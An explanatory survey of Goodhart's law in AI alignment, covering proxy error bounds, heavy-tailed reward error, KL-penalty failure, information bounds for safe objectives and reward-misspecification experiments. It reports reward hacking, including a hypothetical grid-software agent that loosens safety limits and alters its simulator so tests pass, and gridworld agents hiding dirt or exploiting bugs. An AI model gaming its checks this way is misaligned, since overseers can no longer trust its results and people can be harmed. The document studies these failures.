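The spike construction fails if the researchers can limit the uniform error. At b, the proxy gives 1 to an outcome worth 0, so its uniform error is 1, the largest possible. If the uniform error were at most 0.1, a maximiser would reach an outcome worth at least 0.8, by the same rule as before. The second test nearly meets this condition because it limits the gap to α on nearly all outcomes. But any β above zero permits exceptions, and an optimiser can select them. Even with α at 0.1 and β at one in a billion, the test therefore guarantees nothing about the value of the outcome a maximiser reaches.

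Testing a utility function on random samples cannot rule out errors. If a junction has twenty two-way switches and the function scores one combination wrongly, a test of 100,000 randomly chosen combinations has about a 91% chance of missing it. Researchers could check every combination, but with thirty switches there would be more than a billion. In a continuous world, they could never check every outcome.

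Berner and colleagues prove that choosing each sample in light of the earlier ones doesn't solve the problem for neural networks. They assume the unknown function is itself a network of known size and ask how many of its values any method needs to reconstruct every such network to within a given error at every point. The number grows exponentially with the number of inputs and with the number of layers. For a network with 15 inputs, seven layers of up to 45 units and weights no larger than 2, guaranteeing an error below about 0.001 everywhere would take more samples than there are atoms in the universe. If only the average squared error had to be small, the number would grow much more slowly, as a power of the number of inputs.

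The theorem covers the hardest function in the class, and knowing more about the function can make the task easy. If the researchers knew that it was a polynomial of degree below m in one variable, m samples would determine it exactly. Nobody knows anything comparable about the form of human values.

Coverage alone does not limit the error a test can miss either. Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, study models that score the steps of a piece of reasoning. They divide possible attacks on such a model into cells and prove that the share of cells repaired cannot by itself limit the worst flaw in the rest. They illustrate this with an artificial grid of 576 cells, where the worst flaw starts at a severity of 1 and a search gradually finds cells to repair.

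| Share of cells repaired | Severity of the worst remaining flaw |
|---|---|
| 29% | 1.00 |
| 55% | 0.95 |
| 82% | 0.95 |
| 96% | 0.62 |
| 99.8% | 0.15 |

Raising the share of cells repaired from 55% to 82% did not change the worst flaw. The share repaired does limit the average severity and the number of bad cells, but an optimiser looks for the worst cell.

Testing can guarantee a limit on the worst severity if severity cannot change too quickly from one attack to the next. Shihab and Afrin prove that if severity changes by at most L per unit of distance, and every possible attack lies within a distance r of a tested one, the worst severity is at most the worst tested severity plus L × r. The same reasoning applies to the gap between a proxy and true utility. A spike of height 1 and radius 0.1 has a slope of about 10, so a slope limit of 1 would exclude it.

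This kind of test requires many points when the world has many dimensions. If L is 1 and the researchers want every outcome to lie within 0.1 of a tested one in each dimension, they need five test points per dimension, or about 10 million tests in ten dimensions and 95 trillion in twenty. If no tested gap exceeds 0.05, the uniform error is at most 0.15 and regret at most 0.3. The researchers also have to know the limit on the slope before they start. They can't establish it from the tests, because a steep spike could lie between any two of the points.

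A directed search like the one used by Bukharin and colleagues is a more practical way to find errors, because it looks where an optimiser would. They added the responses it found to the training data, and after two rounds the search no longer succeeded. But as Shihab and Afrin note about their own search method, a search gives only a lower bound on the worst flaw. A stronger search or optimiser could still find a worse one.

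## Random error and how extreme it can be

The errors in the previous section's catastrophic proxies occur where they do the most harm. Errors in a learned or measured proxy may be closer to random. In a simple model, each option's proxy score is its true utility plus a random error. The loss from choosing the highest score depends on the error's probability distribution, especially on how often the error is extreme.

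### The optimiser's curse

Choosing the option with the highest score selects for positive error as well as value, because both raise the score. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that the chosen option should therefore be worth less than its score on average, even if the scores are unbiased, meaning that each option's error averages zero.

Suppose three options are all worth 0, and their errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three scores averages 0.85, so someone who picks that option and trusts its score will, on average, expect 0.85 and get 0. This disappointment shrinks as the options move apart in value, because the best one is then more likely to score highest even without a favourable error. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) puts the average disappointment at 0.54 when neighbouring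 options differ by 1, and at 0.07 when they differ by 3. The original paper gave 0.22 and 0.00 because of a faulty simulation.

Disappointment is not the same as regret. When all three options are worth 0, nothing better was available, so regret is zero.

Smith and Winkler's Bayesian remedy moves each score towards the value expected beforehand, and moves less reliable scores further. If all the scores are equally reliable, this removes the disappointment but leaves the ranking, and therefore the regret, unchanged. If some scores are noisier than others, it can change the choice. Suppose true utilities are normal with mean 0 and variance 1. An option that scores 3 with an error variance of 4 has an expected utility of 0.6, while one that scores 2 with an error variance of 1 has an expected utility of 1, so the option with the lower score is the better choice.

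### Normal error

If utility and error are independent and both normal, the loss has a simple formula. Let ρ be the correlation between proxy and utility, σ the standard deviation of utility, and τ that of the proxy. Let m be the average highest value among n draws from a standard normal distribution. Measuring everything from the mean:

- the best of n options has an average utility of mσ;
- the highest of n proxy scores averages mτ;
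- an option with a proxy score of p has an expected utility of ρ(σ/τ)p.

Substituting the second line into the third gives the chosen option an expected utility of ρmσ. The optimiser therefore achieves a fraction ρ of the attainable gain over a random pick, however many options it searches. If utility and error have equal variances, ρ is about 0.71. The table gives the results in standard deviations of utility.

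| Options searched | Utility of the best option | Utility of the chosen option | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 0.45 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 0.95 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 3.44 | 1.42 |

With 1,000 options, the winning score averages 4.58, and half of that is error. The uniform error is about 3.4, so the 2ε rule allows regret of almost 7. The actual regret is much smaller because the option with the largest error is usually not very valuable, and a better option with a smaller error often outscores it.

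Value is not fragile in this model, since the optimiser can keep half of the attainable gain even when the error's standard deviation is 1.7 times that of utility, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.5. Keeping 90% requires the error's standard deviation to be below about half that of utility. Neither limit gets stricter as the search grows, although absolute regret slowly rises.

### Heavier tails

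Extreme errors are very rare under a normal distribution. They are more common under an exponential distribution, where the probability of a larger error falls by the same factor with each additional unit of size. They are more common still under a power law, where that probability falls by the same factor each time the size doubles. A power law is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential.

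The tail of the error distribution determines how strongly a high score indicates high utility. Suppose equal numbers of options are worth 0 and 1, and one of them scores 10. Its error is 10 if it is worth 0 and 9 if it is worth 1. If errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1, an error of 9 is about 13,000 times as likely as an error of 10, so the option is almost certainly worth 1. If errors are exponential with a mean of 1, the ratio is 2.7 at every high score. If the error's probability density falls as the fourth power of its size, the ratio is 1.5 at a score of 10 and 1.04 at a score of 100, so a very high score is almost no evidence of high utility.

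In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) work out the consequences for an optimiser that keeps only the options scoring in the top share α. The table applies their setting to a utility spread evenly between 0 and 1. All three errors have a standard deviation of 0.087, which gives a correlation of 0.96 between proxy and utility. The power-law error is the fourth-power one, and its smallest value is 0.1.

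| Options kept | Average utility, normal error | Average utility, exponential error | Average utility, power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Top 5% | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| Top 0.0001% | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.52 |

With exponential error, further selection stops raising average utility once the threshold is above the highest possible utility, which here happens at about the top 9%. Every option then needs positive error to pass, and raising the threshold cuts each option's chance of passing by the same factor, so the mix of good and bad options stays the same. With power-law error, average utility peaks near the top 8%, and further selection lowers it to that of a random pick.

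El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove the exponential and power-law results for evenly spread utility. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) extends the pattern to any bounded utility. With normal error, average utility approaches the maximum. With exponential tails it levels off, and with heavy tails it returns to the average of all the options. Both papers assume that error and utility are independent.

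El-Mhamdi and Hoang also give a rough rule that, under heavier tails, selection becomes risky when the share kept drops below the ratio of the error's standard deviation to that of utility. By this rule, a correlation of 0.9 would justify keeping at least the top 49%, and keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is too cautious for the power-law example in the table, where it would set the limit at 30%.

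If utility is heavy-tailed too, the result depends on which tail is heavier. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove, again assuming independence, that if utility has the heavier power-law tail, the proxy becomes almost perfectly correlated with utility among the top options. If the error has the heavier tail, the correlation becomes negative, though it can take a very strong search for this to happen. In one example, where the error's standard deviation is 1/256 of utility's, the effect appears only among about the top one in four million options.

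### Errors that depend on utility

All these results, for both normal and heavy-tailed error, assume that bad options are no more prone to extreme errors than good ones. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove in one theorem that the harm can be unbounded without this assumption. In their example, utility has no lower limit, and the error has the same mean and variance at every level of utility, but its power-law tail is slightly heavier for worse options. As selection gets stronger, worse options make up more of those that pass, so average utility falls without limit. A rough calculation suggests that the fall is extremely slow. Utility starts with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1, and its mean reaches about −10 only when scores are more than 10^50 times the size of a typical error.

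Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study two cases in which utility and error can be dependent. In the first, they are jointly normal and may be correlated. As long as utility has the larger variance, stronger selection raises expected utility without limit. Among the selected options, the correlation between proxy and utility shrinks towards zero, but this does no harm, so the paper calls the case benign.

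The formula for the share kept also holds under this kind of dependence, because its derivation requires only that proxy and utility are jointly normal. But the correlation between them can be negative if the error has a larger variance than utility. Suppose utility has a variance of 1, the error has a variance of 4, and their covariance is −1.5. The correlation is then −0.35, and choosing the highest score is worse than choosing at random.

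In Majka and El-Mhamdi's other case, utility follows an exponential distribution with a minimum of 0 and a mean of 1. The error has a power-law tail, and large errors occur mostly when utility is low. Selection drives average utility to its minimum. Surprisingly, at a given high score threshold, average utility is lower when the error's tail is lighter, but fewer options also reach the threshold. Comparing equal shares of options removes the difference, and keeping the top one in a thousand leaves an average utility of about 0.001 whatever the tail's exponent.

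Even normally distributed error can do harm if its size depends on utility. Gui and colleagues prove that if the error's spread is largest at one level of utility, sufficiently strong selection leads to options at that level, even if that level is below average. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) analyses the case where a language model gives n answers to a problem and a reward model picks one. Suppose the scores of correct and incorrect answers are both normally distributed, and correct answers have the higher average but incorrect ones vary more. Small samples then favour correct answers, but as n grows, the highest-scoring incorrect answer overtakes the highest-scoring correct one at roughly n = exp(d²/(2v²)), where d is the difference between the averages and v is the difference between the standard deviations.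 If d is 1, this happens at about 7 answers when v is 0.5 and about 3,000 when v is 0.25.

### Why a penalty on divergence can fail

When developers train a language model against a reward model, they usually subtract a penalty for departing from a reference policy. The penalty is typically proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the new policy's outputs, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each output is than under the reference policy. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that the penalty can fail if the proxy reward has a heavy tail under the reference policy. However high a target is set for the average proxy reward, some policy exceeds it with a KL divergence as close to zero as one likes.

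Suppose the reference policy's proxy reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³, so it exceeds 1,000 one time in a billion. A policy that raises that probability to 1%, and otherwise behaves like the reference policy, increases the average proxy reward by about 15 at a KL divergence of about 0.15. A policy that instead raises the probability of exceeding a million to one in 100,000 also gains about 15, but its divergence is only about 0.0003. If the tail were exponential, with probability e^(−t), the same method would need a divergence of around 15 for the same gain, and using more extreme outputs would not reduce that divergence.

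The second policy behaves like the reference policy 99.999% of the time, so its average true utility is almost unchanged unless utility also has extreme values. This argument does not require error and utility to be independent, but Kwa and colleagues' positive result does. They show that if error and utility are independent and light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, the best policy under a KL penalty reaches arbitrarily high utility as the penalty weakens.

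The negative result proves that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training with a fixed penalty is more likely to increase both reward and divergence, and that this might still raise utility. They think failure is likely if the developer caps the divergence or adjusts the penalty to keep the divergence at a target. A bounded reward prevents this kind of failure but can introduce another error. For example, a trading agent with capped rewards has no incentive to pursue gains or avoid losses beyond the cap.

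### What researchers have found in reward models

Kwa and colleagues examined the score distributions of two open reward models. Scores for 30,000 random token sequences looked approximately normal for a small model based on Pythia 1.4B, but it was unclear whether they were for a larger one, Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's scores looked approximately normal for 16,000 texts written by a chat model, which are closer to what a reward model scores in practice.

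A directed search for sequences that Starling scores highly also found one that scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but the chat model was extraordinarily unlikely to produce it. A policy that used this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 and gain only about 0.02 in reward, whereas a heavy tail allows enormous gains with little KL divergence. The search covered a tiny part of more than 10^2000 possible sequences, so it could not rule out a heavy tail.

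*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) also reports that scores from common open reward models often look light-tailed on prompts like those the models were trained on, so its experiments had to add heavy tails artificially. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) found large differences in tail shape across 500 prompts, but it uses "heavy tail" differently, for scores that cluster near a fixed maximum.

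A light-tailed score suggests a light-tailed error, but it does not show whether the error depends on utility. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this dependence explains why other researchers have seen overoptimisation in language models whose reward models appear light-tailed. Two later studies support this by comparing scores with correct answers. Yano and colleagues used a dataset with 10,000 responses to each problem, covering 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. Correct responses had higher average scores, but the scores of incorrect ones often varied more, so an incorrect response can get the highest score in a large search.

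Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 responses to each prompt. The top-scoring eighth of responses was correct more often than the average response in 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, and all six exceptions were in code generation. In the worst of these, choosing the top-scoring response out of 32 gave a correct answer 17 percentage points less often than choosing at random. The spread of the top scores alone did no better than chance at predicting where limiting the number of responses would help. Measurements of score tails, including those of Kwa and colleagues, are therefore weak evidence about harm.

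### Estimating a tail from samples

Under these models, the shape of the error's tail can matter more than the error's average size. Normal error with a standard deviation 1.7 times that of utility leaves half of the attainable gain after any amount of search. The power-law error in the table has a standard deviation only 0.3 times that of utility, yet it removes almost all of the gain at the top one in a million. The average size of the error is also much easier to measure than the shape of its tail.

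A common way to measure a tail is the Hill estimator. It divides each of the K largest values in a sample by the (K+1)th largest, then averages the logarithms of the results. If K is 3 and the four largest values are 8, 4, 3 and 2, the average is 0.83. For a power law, where the probability of a value above x falls in proportion to 1/x^a, this average estimates 1/a, so a would be about 1.2 here. With a true power law, the estimate should settle as K varies. Kwa and colleagues found that it did not settle for Starling's scores on the chat model's texts, and took this as a lack of evidence for a heavy tail. Hsu and colleagues warn that their version of the estimator can be very noisy with fewer than 50 samples.

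A larger random sample can catch rarer errors, but it will probably still miss any that are much rarer than one in the sample size. As with the twenty-switch junction, an optimiser that searches more options may still find them. Gui and colleagues prove a general version of this. If two proxies differ only in the top share δ of their scores, the expected utilities from choosing the best of N options differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)^N of the utility range. The difference is therefore very small until N approaches 1/δ, and no test on a finite set of options can guarantee that a larger search will be safe.

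A heavy tail can also be harmless at any realistic scale. In simulations by Gui and colleagues, a strongly heavy-tailed error reduced utility within 512 options. A milder one showed no decline, though it must eventually cause one. By their formula for how fast utility returns to the average, the milder error would need about 10^32 options to bring it as close as the stronger one does with 512. To set a tolerance threshold, a designer therefore needs to know how far into the tail the optimiser will search, as well as whether the tail is heavy.

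## How much information a safe objective must contain

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a capable agent does catastrophically badly on average if its proxy carries too little information about the true reward. Cross and colleagues prove only that catastrophic proxies exist.

Information is measured in bits, where one bit is the information gained from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If the true reward function is equally likely to be any of eight candidates and the proxy reveals which, the proxy carries three bits. If a designer conveys preferences in a fixed-length message, such as a file of human choices, the message must contain at least as many bits as the proxy carries.

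Bits measure how much information a proxy carries about the true reward, which is different from its uniform or average error. A proxy with a flipped sign carries complete information about the true reward but ranks outcomes in reverse order. So although a minimum number of bits can be necessary for safety, no number is sufficient.

### Two baselines and a threshold

Marklund and colleagues place their catastrophe threshold between two baselines. The upper baseline, illustrated by the untrained robot, is the best average true reward from a policy chosen without any information. The lower baseline, illustrated by the superintelligent robot with a random goal, is the best average true reward from maximising an unrelated reward function with full knowledge of the environment.

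A small example shows why the upper baseline can be much higher. Suppose an agent has 1,000 policies. 900 of them achieve nothing and lead to the same harmless outcome. The other 100 each lead to a different outcome, and only one of those outcomes is harmless. Harmless outcomes are worth 1 and the rest 0. An agent that picks a policy at random averages 0.901. An agent that maximises a random reward function is equally likely to favour any of the 101 outcomes, and since only two are harmless, it averages 0.02.

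For a coding agent that maintains an energy grid's software, the upper baseline is the value of the grid as people run it now. An agent acting at random would struggle to get a single code change accepted. A very capable agent rewarded for few outages and for passing simulated tests might loosen the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns, then alter the simulator so that the tests still pass. The designer could forbid this trick, but Marklund and colleagues think there are too many others to list in advance.

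The clearest criticism of the lower baseline comes from the same researchers. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) call this kind of baseline problematic because it depends on what an agent with an unrelated goal would achieve, which is not obvious in most environments. They say they used such a baseline in an early version of the other paper.

The new upper baseline is the value of the future if nobody deploys the agent. The new lower baseline is the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences, defined as one drawn from the distribution with the shortest computer program. In the building game Minecraft, this might be randomly placed blocks, or nothing but air. The player's city would be gone, but the world would almost certainly not contain the buildings the player most detests. In a simple grid example, the two baselines are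 worth about 7.8 and 0, so an agent that destroys half the difference leaves a value of 3.9.

The new definition depends on the choice of programming language, as simplicity priors do. Marklund and colleagues concede that one could construct a language in which the best state is also the simplest, though they regard such cases as pathological. The original theorem still holds under the new baseline, because the theorem's assumptions imply that every unrelated objective does equally well on average. The new baseline mainly affects how to apply the theorem to real environments.

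### The bound

Let T be the catastrophe threshold. Let b be the average true reward from an unrelated objective plus half its standard deviation, an addition that allows for negative rewards. An outcome's attainability is the highest probability with which an agent that knows its environment could bring it about, averaged over the environments it might face. Let a be the attainability of the most attainable outcome. If the agent's average true reward is at least T, Theorem 1 says that the proxy carries at least this many bits:

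(1/a) × [T·log₂(T/b) + (1 − T)·log₂((1 − T)/(1 − b))]

The term in square brackets is a KL divergence that reflects the information needed to find one safe outcome. With T = 0.5 and b = 0.01, it is about 2.3 bits. It grows slowly as safe outcomes become rarer, to 4.0 bits at b = 0.001 and 9.0 bits at b = 0.000001.

The factor 1/a reflects how many alternatives the proxy has to cover. If each safe outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, an agent working down a list of them would try about a million on average before finding one it can reach. The table keeps the first factor at 2.3 bits. Its last column assumes that people supply the information by choosing between pairs of outcomes, making one choice every ten seconds for 2,000 hours a year. Each choice conveys at most one bit.

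| Attainability of the most attainable outcome | Minimum information | Size as a file | Minimum working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,300 bits | 0.3 kilobytes | 6.5 hours |
| 1 in a million | 2.3 million bits | 290 kilobytes | 3.2 years |
| 1 in a billion | 2.3 billion bits | 290 megabytes | 3,200 years |
| 1 in a trillion | 2.3 trillion bits | 290 gigabytes | 3.2 million years |

### Why the factors multiply

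Marklund and colleagues explain the multiplication with a toy case. Each outcome in an endless list has a 1% chance of being safe and a 1 in 1,000 chance of being attainable, and all these chances are independent. Safe outcomes are worth 1 and all others are worth 0. The same pattern results if every outcome gets a random label from 1 to 1,000, one label is drawn, and only the outcomes with that label are attainable.

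The designer has to fix the proxy before the draw. The agent then learns the label drawn and picks the proxy's highest-rated outcome with that label. The highest-rated outcome must therefore be good for each of the 1,000 labels, although the agent will use only one of them.

A label's favourite outcome has a 1% chance of being safe, and raising that chance to 50% takes at least 2.3 bits of information about the outcomes with that label. Since the rewards are independent, this information reveals nothing about the other labels, so the total for all 1,000 labels is at least 2,300 bits. Concentrating the information on some labels doesn't reduce the total. Making the favourite certain to be safe for half the labels, and ignoring the rest, would take 6.6 bits for each of those 500 labels, or about 3,300 bits.

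An agent that treats the proxy as evidence instead of taking it literally faces the same limit. It can replace each outcome's score with its expected true reward given the whole proxy. The proof shows that this never lowers average performance, but it adds no information, so the bound still applies.

### Whether the requirement is prohibitive

At an attainability of one in a million, the file would be about as long as a short book, and a small team could make the choices in a year. At one in a trillion, no team could make enough choices. The designer might then use other sources, such as text that people have already written, since the bound counts all the information the proxy contains about the true reward, regardless of its source.

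Marklund and colleagues suggest far larger numbers for the coding agent. An outcome for this agent is the whole future sequence of requests, data and logs that it receives, and specifying one might take terabytes. Because any given sequence is very unlikely to be attainable, the designer might have to list millions or billions of them. Even a million sequences of one terabyte each would total more than three million times the largest figure in the table.

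This estimate is much less certain than the theorem. Describing one particular outcome in full may take a terabyte, but the theorem concerns only the information needed to find some safe outcome. If safety depended on a million independent yes-or-no details all being right, specifying them would take at most a million bits, or about an eighth of a megabyte. It would take terabytes only if trillions of details all had to be right. Nobody has measured how rare or how attainable safe outcomes are in a system like this.

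### Outcomes that resemble each other

Theorem 1 assumes that rewards are independent across outcomes, so learning that one outcome is good gives no information about any other. Human preferences are not independent in this way. Somebody who wants the grid to stay up will value two outcomes equally if they differ only by a millisecond in the timing of one log entry.

Theorem 2 allows a limited form of generalisation by grouping outcomes. Outcomes in the same group have the same reward, and different groups have independent rewards. The bound has the same form, but a is now the chance that the agent can reach some outcome in a group. That is usually easier than reaching a specific outcome, so the bound is usually lower.

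Marklund and colleagues argue that this would hardly help the coding agent's designer. They consider an environment in which each policy leads to exactly one outcome, and suppose that the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable. The group is then no easier to reach than a single outcome.

The answer depends almost entirely on that supposition. For example, a group might contain a million outcomes, each attainable with probability one in a million. If they are all attainable or unattainable together, the bound stays at 2.3 million bits. If their attainability is independent, the agent can reach at least one of them 63% of the time, and the bound falls to 3.7 bits.

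The lower figure seems more accurate for details nobody cares about. A complete log is hard to attain partly because it includes things the agent can't control, such as the exact moment of each request. An agent that can't produce one log can often produce another that people value just as much, so one unattainable outcome doesn't make the whole group unattainable.

However, Theorem 2 also assumes that the agent already knows the groups. This requires knowing which differences matter to people, and the bound doesn't count that information. For example, two logs might look alike even though only one comes from a grid with working safety limits. Marklund and colleagues doubt that real preferences ever divide into exact groups, and they leave other forms of generalisation to future work.

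### What the agent knows and what the objective judges

Marklund and colleagues say their results apply to any objective that modern industrial AI development produces. The bound holds whether the designer writes the reward in code, learns it from choices or derives it from a written set of principles, but only if the agent and its environment meet conditions that a development method doesn't guarantee.

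One condition of the theorem is that the agent knows its environment and finds the policy that maximises the proxy. A less capable agent may never discover the outcomes that make the proxy dangerous. The theorem doesn't establish how capable an agent must be for the proxy to become dangerous.

The theorem also assumes that what is attainable is independent of what is good. Marklund and colleagues point out that the present state of the world reveals a lot about human preferences, which is a reason to doubt this assumption. People have changed the world to suit themselves, and evolution has given them preferences suited to the world they live in, such as wanting oxygen on a planet that has it. If good outcomes are easier to reach from this starting point, a safe proxy may need fewer bits than the theorem requires.

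The restriction to objectives that judge only outcomes ("consequentialist" in the title) may matter most. In the example with 1,000 policies, a designer could pick one policy at random and write an objective that gives it 1 and every other policy 0. This objective carries no information about the true reward, yet the agent averages 0.901. The bound does not apply because the objective scores the policy itself rather than its outcomes.

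Such an objective is safe but useless. A more practical objective, also based on actions, might reward an agent for imitating people. But the designer then needs people who can demonstrate the right actions, whereas an objective based on outcomes can reward an agent for curing cancer when nobody knows how. Marklund and colleagues see both the promise and the danger of superintelligence in objectives based on outcomes. They also note that many current systems stop training before deployment and do not explicitly maximise such an objective afterwards. They leave open whether those systems might still behave as if they did.

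### A little information and weak optimisation

A tiny amount of information can help when the optimiser is weak enough. Marklund and colleagues call this Goldilocks' Law. They start with a uniform distribution over the policies that do best on average without any information. The agent then shifts probability between these policies to maximise λ times the expected proxy reward, minus the KL divergence from the starting distribution. A higher λ means more optimisation pressure.

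They prove that for any amount of information above zero, some proxy carrying no more than that amount, with some λ above zero, gives a higher average true reward than acting without information. The theorem requires only that the starting policies have some chance of differing in true value.

The proof uses a proxy equal to a small multiple of the true reward plus random noise. When λ is tiny, the noise is as likely to favour a good policy as a bad one, so its effects cancel on average and the true-reward term produces a small gain. As λ rises, the agent increasingly seeks out large positive errors in the noise.

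The example with 1,000 policies shows both effects. Suppose the proxy is the true reward plus an independent normal error for each outcome, with a standard deviation of 1. If the designer knows nothing in advance about which outcomes are harmless, this proxy carries at most about 1.4 bits of information. The average true reward rises from 0.901 to about 0.92 when λ is near 0.5. As λ grows without limit, the average falls below 0.16, because a large error is much more likely to occur among the 99 harmful outcomes than among the two harmless ones.

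The theorem shows that a suitable proxy and λ exist, but it doesn't provide a way to find them or predict the size of the gain. Even weak optimisation does harm if the proxy reverses people's preferences. Developers weaken optimisation by adding KL penalties or stopping training early, but both also limit how useful the system can become.

### Learning preferences after deployment

Marklund and colleagues therefore suggest that the agent should keep learning what people want while it acts. It could get feedback on its behaviour from the designer, ask about outcomes it is unsure of, and learn about preferences from the environment.

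In the toy case, the designer has to provide for all 1,000 labels before the draw, which takes at least 2,300 bits. After the draw, only one label matters, and the minimum drops to 2.3 bits. If the attainability were one in a trillion, the minimum would drop from 2.3 trillion bits to the same 2.3 bits.

To save this much, the designer has to recognise a safe outcome when the agent proposes one, and the agent has to ask before it does anything irreversible. Marklund and colleagues do not prove that continual learning prevents catastrophe, and they leave the question of when it can to future research.

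## Experiments in simulated tasks where the true objective is known

In a simulated task, researchers can measure the loss from an ordinary training run whose designer made a typical mistake in the reward. The bounds in the earlier sections don't give this loss, because they cover worst cases or averages over idealised rewards. Researchers write down the true reward function, alter it to make a proxy, train an agent on the proxy alone, and score the agent's behaviour by both functions. By repeating this with increasingly large errors, they can measure the tolerance threshold directly.

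*Q-Learning Lab* (2026) gives an exact threshold for one error in a small world with pits that the agent should avoid. A one-line edit adds a reward for entering a pit. Once that reward exceeds 7.774, the best policy under the edited reward function is to head for the nearest pit. With a reward of 20, trained agents did this in all ten runs. With a reward of 5, the best policy still avoids the pits, but agents with too little training went for them anyway. The researchers at first attributed this to the reward function rather than the agent.

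Policies should be scored by both functions because one that fails completely on the true objective can still score well on the proxy. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) compares two hand-written policies in 20 random layouts. The policy that carries dirt to a bin has a proxy score of 23.9 and a true score of 3.6. The other conceals any dirt it stands on, and has a proxy score of 24.0 and a true score of 0.

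### Nine plausible mistakes

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) was an early systematic study of this kind. Its agents controlled some of the cars on a simulated road, set social-distancing rules in a simulated COVID-19 epidemic, flew a plane in the Atari game Riverraid, or gave insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes.

They wrote nine faulty proxies for these tasks, with three kinds of error. A proxy with wrong weights includes the right factors but gives them the wrong importance. One with a wrong concept uses different factors to represent the goal, such as speed in place of commute time. One with a wrong scope measures only part of the task.

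| Task | Error in the proxy | Kind of error | Did true reward fall as agents became more capable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | Weights | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Weights | Yes, abruptly |
| Traffic | Uses speed instead of commute time | Concept | Yes, abruptly |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Scope | Yes, abruptly |
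| Epidemic | Penalises harm to health too little | Weights | No |
| Epidemic | Ignores political cost | Concept | Yes, abruptly |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | Weights | No |
| Riverraid | Penalises shooting | Concept | No |
| Insulin | Uses health risk instead of cost | Concept | Yes, but not abruptly |

True reward fell for five of the nine proxies. Wrong weights did harm in one case out of four and wrong concepts in three out of four, which fits the earlier calculations in which moderate errors of emphasis did much less harm than omissions. But nine hand-picked proxies are too few to establish a rate. Pan and colleagues plot the size of each fall but don't express it as regret. They also don't vary the size of each error, so their results identify harmful mistakes but don't show how large each can be before it does harm.

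The experiments varied the agent's capability, mainly by changing the size of its neural network by a factor of between 100 and 10,000, depending on the task. As checks, other experiments trained the Riverraid agent for longer, let the cars choose their acceleration more precisely, and gave the epidemic agent more test results. With more precise control, the cars' proxy reward stayed roughly constant while their true reward fell. More test results had a similar but smaller effect.

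The table lists the Riverraid proxy with too little weight on smooth movement as harmless, but training on it for longer first raised true reward and then lowered it, which complicates the count of five. Whether this error is tolerable therefore depends on how the agent becomes more capable.

Each abrupt fall in true reward came with a change in behaviour, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition. In the traffic task that rewards speed, small networks let their cars merge, which slightly slowed the others, while larger networks kept their cars on the ramp. In the epidemic task, the larger network imposed restrictions much earlier, which kept both average restrictions and intensive-care use low. The true reward was still lower, because it includes a penalty for strict rules without visible illness, which are politically damaging.

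The insulin result depends on whose preferences count as true. Larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues assume the patient wants the cheapest treatment, and put a hospital visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32. At those prices, one visit costs as much as about 4,200 units of insulin, and the larger networks' treatment cost more overall. A patient who cares mainly about health would consider the same change an improvement.

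More capable agents can also serve the true objective better, even with a faulty proxy. In Riverraid, the true reward was the game score, and one proxy rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks shot less but flew further, earning points for each checkpoint they passed. But some agents exploited a bug that kept the plane at the start of the level, where it survived without playing.

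Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between proxy and true reward over 30 runs of a policy, once near the start of training and once when the proxy reward was highest. The correlation was lower at the later point but usually still strongly positive, even in some cases where true reward had fallen, so the harmful proxies were not obviously bad. A correlation across runs of one policy doesn't show how the two rewards change when training replaces that policy with a different one. It was still somewhat useful as a warning, since true reward didn't fall for the pairs of rewards with the highest correlations and fell most for the pair with a negative correlation.

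### Random proxies at measured distances

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) varied the size of the error. They generated thousands of small worlds of several types: grids of up to 14 by 14 cells, grids with a cliff the agent can slip off, branching trees, and worlds of up to 512 states with random transitions. In each world they drew two random reward functions and treated one as the true reward. They then made ten proxies by mixing in increasing amounts of the other.

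They measured error with a version of the STARC distance, the angle between the two adjusted reward functions. At 0° the functions rank all policies identically, and at 180° they rank policies in opposite orders. Two random functions in a large world are usually close to 90° apart. If they are also equally large, a half-and-half mixture of the two is about 45° from each.

To vary optimisation pressure, they rewarded the agent for acting randomly and gradually reduced that reward, so that its policy moved from random behaviour to the proxy's optimum. They got similar results with a second method, in which the agent's probability of choosing an action rises exponentially with how good the action looks. They scaled true return so that the worst policy earns 0 and the best earns 1, and measured how far it had fallen from its peak when pressure reached its maximum.

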